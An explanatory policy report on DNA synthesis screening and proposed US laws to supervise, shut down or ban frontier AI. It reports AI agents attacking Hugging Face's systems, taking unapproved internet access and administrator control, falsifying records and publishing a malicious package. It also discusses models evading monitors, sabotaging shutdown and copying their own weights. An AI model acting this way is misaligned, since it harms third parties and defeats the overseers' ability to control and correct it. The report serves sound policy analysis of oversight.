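False alarms add to these costs and can hold up legitimate research. They occur mainly because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so a match may be to a gene that has nothing to do with disease. A 2004 federal law had a similar problem. It banned unauthorised work with any virus containing more than 85% of the smallpox virus's gene sequence, a definition that arguably included the virus used to make smallpox vaccine. Chance matches are rare even at the new threshold of 50 nucleotides, because four possible letters in each position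 give 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, different sequences.

Better lists can reduce the problem. The 2024 framework let suppliers exempt sequences that matched a dangerous organism but posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Under NSTM-6, NIST will maintain a common list and the algorithm behind it, which should at least stop suppliers from reaching different answers about the same order. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, proposes that by 2030, 90% of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while ordering remains cheap and easy for legitimate customers. NIST's tests should show how far suppliers are from that target, provided they count harmless orders wrongly flagged as well as dangerous ones missed.

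Screening also leaves other routes open. Gronvall points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic. These are good reasons not to rely on screening alone, but screening is still worth doing because it costs little by comparison and might stop an attack before anyone needs a hospital.

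### Britain, Europe and suppliers elsewhere

Britain published screening guidance for suppliers and customers of synthetic DNA in October 2024. It is similar in scope to the American guidance of 2023, but it is voluntary and following it is not a condition of funding.

The European Union may soon have stricter rules than the United States. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen orders, whoever the customer is. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. New Zealand has a similar proposal, but it has stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms.

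Most suppliers have no such rules to follow. China, for example, has no national screening policy, although the large Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke take part in the international consortium and attest that they screen. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so.

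Critics can argue that American rules will send a determined buyer abroad. Mehta and Hopkins reply that American customers make 30 to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and that many foreign suppliers will comply to keep their business. They estimate that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That estimate seems optimistic for NSTM-6, because a foreign company could screen only the orders from federally funded American laboratories. It is more plausible for a law like S. 3741, especially alongside the European one. A supplier that had to screen for both markets might find it simpler to screen all its customers, but one that sold only in countries without rules would have no reason to change.

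## What would the bills to test and supervise AI developers do?

Several proposals in Congress would let companies keep building more powerful models, but under federal supervision. They differ mainly in how far they let companies judge safety for themselves. None has become law, and any bill still pending on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so they matter mostly as drafts for the next Congress.

The U.S. House of Representatives lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. On November 19, Lori Trahan, its lead Democrat, released a revised version without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The same day, two Democrats and a Republican outlined a stricter bill, the SAFE AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). *The strongest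 AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the three House members had turned their outline into a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced a third bill, the MONITOR Act.

Senate leaders have been negotiating separately. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of a draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would give developers a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. An older Senate bill, S. 2938, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic's chief executive,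 Dario Amodei, outlined his own proposed legislation in a November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2".

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Senate draft | S. 2938 | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Frontier developers | Developers of advanced models | Developers of the most capable models | Developers above a compute threshold | Frontier developers |
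| Tests and reports | Safety framework, yearly audit, incident reports, and outside assessment of the biggest companies | Tests before internal or public use, safety framework, incident reports | Evaluation before release | Design to prevent catastrophe; testing under negotiation | Federal tests before release | Risk assessments and outside tests |
| Who evaluates | Licensed private verifiers, chosen by the developer in the July text | Government staff inside the company | Private verifiers | Disputed | Energy Department | Outside testers, with evaluators inside companies |
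| Who can stop a model | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Commerce regulator, which must approve each release | The government, subject to court challenge | No release unless the developer takes part | The government, which could also block training |
| Penalty | July text: up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying a stop order | Civil penalties | – | – | At least $1 million a day | – |
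| State law | July text displaces several kinds; November text leaves stronger laws in place | Stronger laws stay | Stronger laws stay | Displaced | No override | – |
| Status | July text in committee; revision has no Republican sponsor | Discussion draft | Introduced | No text as of mid-September | In committee since 2025 | Essay |

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the Commerce Department about dangerous incidents. If the company has also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years, it must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has done so. The top tier starts at $5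 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, which probably includes OpenAI, Anthropic and the largest technology groups. A laboratory that spends billions but sells almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier. That seems a mistake, since a model that OpenAI never meant to sell did most of the damage in July.

Companies in the top tier must also retain an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier judges whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models used only internally, while the yearly auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the company and the government at the same time. The company then has 14 days to say what it will do about any weaknesses, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether that is enough.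 The bill sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, but it requires the department to write rules on when a correction becomes mandatory.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the training, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk":

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company must first get a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
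2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one, which needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The company can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. Courts can't review a provisional order before then, except on constitutional grounds.

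A company that disobeys an order could pay up to $10 million a day, which is more than a third of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $10 billion a year. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

This is a much better procedure than the one Anthropic faced in June over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still try to restrict a model by citing some other danger, such as foreign espionage.

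The emergency power is for extreme cases. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below the bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could have stopped OpenAI's tests only by finding that something far worse was about to happen.

### Company judgement or government standards?

The July bill gives verifiers a very loose standard. A model's safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account how likely and how large each is.

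Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but might help someone kill a million people. American regulators usually value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which puts the cost of that disaster at about $13 trillion. If the model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of the disaster, the expected loss is $1.3 billion and the model passes easily, but at 1 in 100 the expected loss is $130 billion and it fails. Verifiers have no test today that could show which probability is closer to the truth.

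The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the July bill lets a company decide first whether to release a dangerous model, even though the company has a strong incentive to release it. The verifier can criticise that decision and the Secretary can reverse it in an emergency, but neither has to approve it beforehand. Trahan's revision would let the government block dangerous models but still sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

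The SAFE AI Act would set such standards. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally or sold them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or the resources it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

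Amodei's outline addresses the same concern with a more limited rule. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Testers could use that time to check whether the new model cheats or sabotages its work before it influences its successor.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers the July FRONTIER Act because it doesn't fix detailed technical standards in law, so licensed verifiers can change their methods as models change. He is right that Congress would write bad technical standards and be slow to correct them. But this is a weak argument against SAFE, because the government would set that bill's standards and could revise them without a new act of Congress.

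Standards would be harder to write for loss of control than for biological misuse, a problem that Europe's Code of Practice also has. For loss of control, rules on containment and monitoring would be more useful than a passing test score, because an inspector can check, for example, whether a test environment can reach the internet.

S. 2938 would put off most of these decisions. Developers couldn't deploy a covered model without meeting the testing programme's obligations, according to a summary by the company ObjectSecurity. This seems to mean that they must take part, since there is no set score that a model must reach. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the results, according to the bill text on congress.wiki. The programme would also develop options, including nationalisation, in case artificial superintelligence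 seemed likely to arise. Collecting evidence before writing standards is reasonable, though it looked more reasonable in 2025, when the bill was new and the July incidents had not happened.

The Senate's duty of care would require a company to design its products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, rather than tell it which tests to run. A general duty can cover dangers that no regulator has thought of. But a company might not know what the law requires until an official or a court decides that it did too little, which would be too late if a catastrophe had already happened.

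### Who picks the evaluator?

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the company chooses a licensed verifier and pays it. Companies choose their financial auditors in much the same way, and banks chose the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies competed for the banks' business and gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. An AI verifier with perhaps six possible clients would have even more reason to please each one.

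The bill includes safeguards against this. Verifiers must be independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. Commerce can demand an extra assessment at any time, and must write rules for revoking the licences of verifiers whose approved models turn out to be unsafe. The government gets each report when the company does, so a company can't quietly send back a bad one for improvement, though it could still look for a more lenient verifier the following year. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could sue only over a death or serious physical injury. A verifier that was merely careless might lose its licence but would not have to pay damages.

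If Commerce assigned verifiers from the licensed pool, it would remove much of the conflict of interest without creating a large new agency. Companies would still pay, perhaps through a common fund, but they couldn't reward a friendly report with another contract. Commerce would have to watch for conflicts and protect trade secrets, as it would anyway under the bill.

SAFE's government evaluators would not depend on the companies for business. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government has to do the work at first because an independent private market doesn't exist yet. Approved private firms could gradually take over once that market develops. Discussing a different proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly notes that with roughly five frontier laboratories to assess, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new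 private industry.

Senators have not settled who should run the safety tests either. Stan describes this as the main fight over the Senate draft, and Klobuchar has said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts. Government testing is also risky because evaluators answer to officials. An administration fighting with a company, as Trump's was with Anthropic early in 2026, could use a bad test result to punish it. Publishing the standards and letting the company appeal would make that harder. The FRONTIER Act's hearings and time limits would be worth copying even in a bill that used government testers.

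### Harm only, or near misses too?

Unlike California's SB 53, the July FRONTIER Act would require a report on any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt, and on any unauthorised access to its weights. The company would have 72 hours to report after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This period would usually start earlier than New York's.

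The rule would have made little difference for the Hugging Face attack, because a report would have been due on July 23, two days after OpenAI told the public. But if the unapproved internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in late May counted as loss of control, a report on it would have been due about six weeks before the attack began.

It is unclear whether this would count as loss of control, because the bill doesn't define the term. A company's lawyers could argue that an agent with an unapproved internet connection is a configuration problem until staff try to stop it and fail. Congress should add a sentence covering any agent that acts outside its authorised environment, because a regulator can do the most good with a report that arrives before anyone is hurt.

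A broader rule would produce more reports, perhaps more than 80 from OpenAI's testing alone if the allegations in California's lawsuit are right. But a federal office could easily read that many, and it could use them to see whether the same failure keeps happening at several laboratories. Airlines and pilots have reported near misses to the US government for decades so that it can spot recurring problems.

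The bill does less about biological misuse. Like SB 53, it does not require reports of misuse that has not yet caused harm. This is a serious omission in a bill meant to cover both dangers. Drafters could fix it by requiring reports of credible attempts to get help with a weapon of mass destruction. Such a rule would need some protection for ordinary users' privacy, since the reports would be about people as well as models.

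Employees could report incidents through the bill's confidential channel, but the July text doesn't protect them from losing their jobs for doing so. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critical commentary, notes that an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, would have protected workers across the whole industry. The omission matters more when the law covers near misses, because often nobody outside the company would know one had happened.

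### Capture, capacity and delay

David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, December 2026), meaning that a leading company wants rules that would protect it from competitors. Suspicion is fair, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation (ARI, 2026), and they can afford compliance teams that a small company can't.

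The heaviest duties in the July FRONTIER Act would not fall on small competitors, because they start at $10 billion in AI spending. A sponsor quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that tying the duties to spending lets smaller companies focus on building technology. Large developers would probably gain more from replacing state laws than from burdening start-ups. The July text would have replaced state laws, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The three newer House and Senate bills leave stronger state laws in place, so these bills are less attractive to the industry.

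The government's ability to do the work is less certain. The Institute for Security and Technology studied an industry framework under which CAISI would test every frontier model before release, but a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff, models could be released before testing was finished. The July FRONTIER Act has a related weakness, because the fees it charges developers would pay only for the register of companies. Congress would have to fund licensing verifiers, reading incident reports and preparing emergency orders separately. New York is charging large developers for its whole office, which seems a better approach.

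Another reason for doubt is that laboratory trials are slow and agents' tendencies are hard to measure. A poor test could reassure officials about a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. This is a good reason not to rely on a single test before release, but a weaker objection to placing evaluators inside a company, where they can read logs and watch how agents behave from day to day.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a remedy that doesn't depend on good tests. A company in Hugging Face's position could sue for its losses. That liability would have given OpenAI a financial reason to keep its agents contained even if no official had thought to check. But liability can't do much about a disaster that causes more damage than the company could pay for, so the bill also needs the power to stop models.

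Delay may be the bills' biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary would get SAFE's emergency power almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. By then, the largest training run could be eight times bigger if growth continued at its recent pace. The most demanding duty in the July FRONTIER Act would take effect no sooner. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once it licensed the first suitable verifier, the largest developers would have a year to hire one. The first assessment could come six months after that, two years or more after the bill passed.

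Some of this delay is hard to avoid, since an agency needs time to hire people and consult on rules. But a company doesn't need 18 months to prepare to report that its agents have broken into someone's computers. Congress could start incident reporting within weeks and leave licensing for later. It should keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. The July text had no such transition, and one supporter quoted by Capitol Releases asked for one.

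### Prospects in 2027

House committees approved 11 AI bills during the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On September 16, Trahan and Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

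Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. From January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Trahan, Beyer, Jacobs and Schiff will be in the majority. Because Thune and Cruz will be in the minority, their draft is unlikely to survive in its September form, particularly its override of state AI laws. "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy", an analysis in *Transformer*, concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need the president's signature.

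Sponsors will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. SAFE has one Republican backer in the House, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who likes that it leaves room for her state to set its own safeguards. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte about the FRONTIER Act. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has argued in *Transformer* that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast, though that argument doesn't commit him to voting for any of these bills.

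President Trump has opposed new legal restrictions on AI companies, but his administration now supervises them quite closely. ARI wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A White House group called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. They describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as in effect a formal version of what the administration already does. Trump may therefore object less to supervision than to laws that limit his discretion. If so, he might accept a bill that gave his Commerce Secretary more power, but would have good reason to dislike the clause in the July FRONTIER Act that makes its emergency orders the only route.

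State law is the obvious thing to bargain over, because the White House wants Congress to override state rules. Democrats could offer a limited override in return for real federal duties. That would give up the main improvement in Trahan's November text, and many of the bill's new supporters would object. Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill that the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him for the only time in his first term. But the defence bill had large majorities in both parties, and no AI bill has yet shown that much support.

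A law requiring incident reports and outside audits, with a narrow emergency power, looks achievable in 2027. Developers have already accepted much of this, and Trump's officials are asking for the audits. Government evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast models improve would be much harder to pass over a veto, and would probably need Trump's support or another incident as alarming as the one in July.

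## What would the bills to shut down, pause or ban advanced AI do?

Three bills in Congress would let the government stop AI systems as well as supervise them. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model after certain incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause work on large models and permanently outlaw the most powerful ones. The third would halt construction of AI data centres. Only the Kill Switch Act has sponsors from both main parties.

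### What the shutdown bill requires

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the shutdown bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at cloud prices. It covers companies that offer such systems to others and made at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

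These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down altogether. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have 90 days to write the rules. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving a customer to an earlier version.

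The revenue test is badly drafted. If "such technology" means a single model, the law would not cover a new model in its first months on sale, because that model would have no revenue from the previous year. The phrase more likely refers to a company's large models in general, and the agency could change the definition. On either reading, a laboratory that spends billions but sells nothing would be exempt.

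Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
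- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The loss-of-control category sets no minimum level of harm, so an AI agent doing office work that changed a safety setting without permission might qualify. The department's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a major product over such a minor incident. But the broad wording would leave a lot to the judgement of a cabinet secretary who answers to the president.

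If the department orders a company to shut down a model on Monday, March 1, 2027, the company must do so as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, and notify users where it can. It has until Wednesday to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The department then has five days to decide, and if it does not answer, the request fails. The company also has until April 30 to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

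The Kill Switch Act gives a company faster access to a court than the July FRONTIER Act, which mostly blocks review during the first 45 days. The FRONTIER Act is fairer in other ways, because the Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for an order and doesn't give the company a chance to fix the problem first. A company that disobeyed an order under the Kill Switch Act could pay up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

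### The incidents it would miss

The sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind two events of the summer, the attack on Hugging Face and the Commerce Department's export-control letter to Anthropic (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). As written, the bill probably would not have applied to either.

Lieu's bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and this exception would cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack happened during a test made up of 898 prepared hacking exercises. The test would not count as red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, because the bill's definition requires a controlled environment and OpenAI did not have one. But "other structured testing" has no such condition. The exception would also cover the incidents at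 Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, although Lieu has cited the British one as a reason to pass his bill this year.

The Anthropic case would not have allowed a shutdown either, but for a different reason. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. But nobody had died and the model had not resisted anyone, and Homeland Security could not have acted on the fear that someone would misuse it. The department also could not shut down a model that gives good advice on growing a virus until one of the listed events had happened.

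Congress could fix the larger problem by limiting the exception to tests where the agent stays inside the test environment. Once an agent reaches somebody else's computers, it makes little difference to the victim whether the developer was running a test.

### What a shutdown order can reach

A company can usually switch off a model on its own servers quickly, as Anthropic did in June. Copies on a partner's servers are harder to stop, because the developer needs a technical or contractual way to do it. The bill helps a little because it also covers companies that run systems incorporating somebody else's model, if they meet the revenue test, so a large cloud company could receive an order itself.

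An order does much less about a copy that has escaped. If a thief takes the weights, or an agent copies them to a hidden server, the developer can no longer turn that copy off. Investigators would have to find the machine, perhaps in another country, and persuade or compel its owner to turn it off. The bill lets the department intervene earlier, because a model that gains unauthorised access to its own weights counts as a loss-of-control scenario. Intervening at that stage works only if somebody notices the access before the copying is finished.

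Nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. By August, officials were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. An American shutdown order could close a company's hosted service and perhaps its download page, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. For example, the malicious package that Mythos 5 published during Anthropic's test would have stayed online until someone removed it.

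The shutdown switch may also fail. In July, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal service, and a switch that depends on such a service is unreliable. A sensible standard would keep the shutdown system separate from anything a model can reach. The bill requires a shutdown capability, but the standards Homeland Security would publish for carrying out a shutdown would be voluntary.

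Shutting down a widely used model could also disrupt a hospital or power company that depends on it. The bill directs the agency to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. These concerns are good reasons to improve the bill, but a company that sells a powerful model should be able to turn it off, and it is hard to find a serious argument against requiring that.

### The ban and the pause

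Sanders and Casar believe an off switch will not be enough. Their bill, announced on September 3 and released on September 23, would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two ways.

One part of the definition compares AI with people. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, covered a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The September 23 text is narrower and covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The other part of the definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity,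 however it compares with people at ordinary work.

The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would have to submit a plan before starting development and get approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

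A board of experts would advise the department. The sponsors want the department to monitor frontier models from development onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown or launch unauthorised cyberattacks. If anyone built a superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction.

People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, the same maximum as under the export-control law that Commerce used against Anthropic. Companies would face dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Dissolution normally ends with a sale of the company's assets. The most valuable asset might be the illegal model, so the department's power to have it destroyed would matter.

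The bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through agreements, cooperation with allies, and export controls. Congress can tell the State Department to pursue a treaty, but it cannot make the president or China agree to one. Sanders urged Trump to work with President Xi Jinping on limits. That same week, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

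### Would it ban models already on sale?

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, OpenAI released a model named Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AGI usually means AI that equals human reasoning, while superintelligence exceeds it. A ban on systems that "match" human performance therefore covers AGI too. If Astra is AGI, the first version of the bill's definition would have outlawed it.

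Whether models on sale in December 2026 meet the definition depends mostly on which humans one compares them with, which neither version specifies.

| Compared with | September 3 wording: match or exceed humans across a broad range | September 23 wording: beat humans in most domains |
|---|---|---|
| An average adult | Very probably covered | Possibly covered |
| A typical professional in each field | Possibly covered | Probably not |
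| The best expert in each field | Probably not | No |

Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 can write software, translate, do advanced mathematics and answer medical questions better than most adults. That is surely a broad range, but whether it covers "most" domains depends on how a court counts them and whether it looks at exam questions or at projects that take weeks. It is much less clear how the models compare with specialists. A model outscored most virologists on written questions in 2025, but the reports that experts produced with Mythos 5.2 in November got low marks for feasibility.

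The phrase about easy modification in the September 3 wording makes the test harder to apply, because people will disagree about what counts as easy. A model that doesn't meet the test by itself might meet it after a company gives it more tools, removes its safeguards or runs hundreds of copies together, as OpenAI did in July.

Whether a model counts as superintelligence matters because the ban would remain after the pause ended. A company with a large but permitted model could wait for the department's rules and then apply for a charter. If Astra counted as superintelligence, OpenAI would have to withdraw it permanently and could not get a charter for it. In that case, the industry would resume work after the pause on models less capable than those it sells today. The sponsors do not describe their bill this way, and Casar has said that it would not pause all AI systems.

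Another clause may be more likely to apply to current models. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Anthropic already judges that its September models could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and OpenAI's agents have falsified records. Stan, however, describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The clause is sensible if the precursors only trigger closer supervision, but an outright ban could remove most of the best models from the market.

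American courts can strike down a criminal law for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The pause would probably survive that test, because a developer can count operations. But a developer could not know before training whether the finished model would beat humans in most domains, or how a prosecutor would measure that. Congress should name the comparison group and the tests, or have the department do so, before anyone risks prison.

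### How long the pause could last

The threshold for the pause is the same one the European Union uses to presume systemic risk, and a tenth of the one in Congress Docket's summary of S. 2938. Even Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from 2024, exceeds it. The EU imposes extra duties on developers of models above the threshold, while this bill would require them to stop the work. Biological models such as Evo 2 fall below the threshold, so work on them could continue.

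The pause has no end date. A new department needs money, staff and a Senate-confirmed secretary, and opponents can delay all three. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. Senators who supported the pause could extend it by refusing to confirm a secretary. A president who opposed it could hire quickly and issue a few weak rules to end it. A fixed term that only a vote of Congress could extend would prevent senators from prolonging the pause this way, and a list of what the rules must contain would make it harder to end the pause with weak ones.

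Sanders had introduced an earlier bill in March to slow AI by limiting its hardware. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on subjects including federal approval of AI products, job losses, electricity bills and the climate. One of these laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. It would slow growth in computing power, but companies could keep training models in their existing data centres.

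### The case for stopping first

The main argument for a pause is that some mistakes cannot be corrected. If a company loses control of a system that can resist every attempt to stop it, a law passed afterwards won't help. Sanders argues that companies that admit they don't fully understand their technology should not be allowed to make it more powerful. Casar compares AI with other industries, where businesses don't set safety rules based on how much risk they are willing to take.

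The companies have accepted part of this in principle. According to Senator Sanders's office, Meta has said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause or delay new models in similar circumstances. But a company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to one that continues. S. 4214 quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, and reports a similar view from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A law could at least make every American company stop at the same time.

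Some employees of AI companies want Congress to ban superintelligence. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as warning that superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and that people should not gamble on it. An engineer at Google DeepMind, Swante Scholz, said the present course would most likely end in existential catastrophe. It seems odd to dismiss such warnings as industry hype, as some people do, when these employees are asking Congress to make their employer's main project illegal.

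The best argument for a pause may be that the supervision bills would be slow to take full effect, and a pause would give the rules time to catch up. The pause would not need to be permanent. Even the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, in a statement quoted in S. 4214, call for a prohibition only until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

### Benefits, rivals and enforcement

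ITIF, a technology policy think tank, calls a ban "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, while many of the worst risks are still speculative. He wants safety work to continue alongside development. Supporters of the bill can reply that people would still benefit from the models it permits, although that depends on the bill's definition not covering today's best models.

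The case for stopping AI development depends heavily on how long the stop would last, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that models more powerful than today's would save a million lives a year. A two-year pause would then lead to two million deaths that those models would have prevented. With eight billion people in the world, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 4,000. A ban lasting a century would lead to 100 million such deaths, and would have to cut the chance by more than 1 in 80. The million is an invented figure, and the calculation leaves out future generations and much else. Still, anyone who takes the danger seriously should find a short pause easy to justify, if it would actually reduce the danger.

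A pause might not reduce the risk. If companies kept buying chips and improving their methods during it, they could resume with a sudden jump. At the recent growth rate of training compute, the first run after a two-year pause might be 16 times larger than the last one before it. The pause would help only if researchers and officials used the time to develop better tests, containment and rules. S. 4214 would limit the build-up of chips, but it ties AI safety to so many other demands that Congress might never agree on how to lift the limit.

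Foreign competition is the objection that matters most in Washington. Castro says China would not stop just because America did, and Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The reply is that building a system nobody can control would not be a win, since its makers would lose control of it too. This is persuasive if control is impossible, but less so if it is only difficult, because a careful developer with a long lead might then be safer than a careless one. Trump also says the United States is ahead "by a lot". If so, it can pause for a while and still be ahead, but a permanent ban would use up any lead. The case for a permanent ban therefore depends on an international agreement, unlike the case for a short pause.

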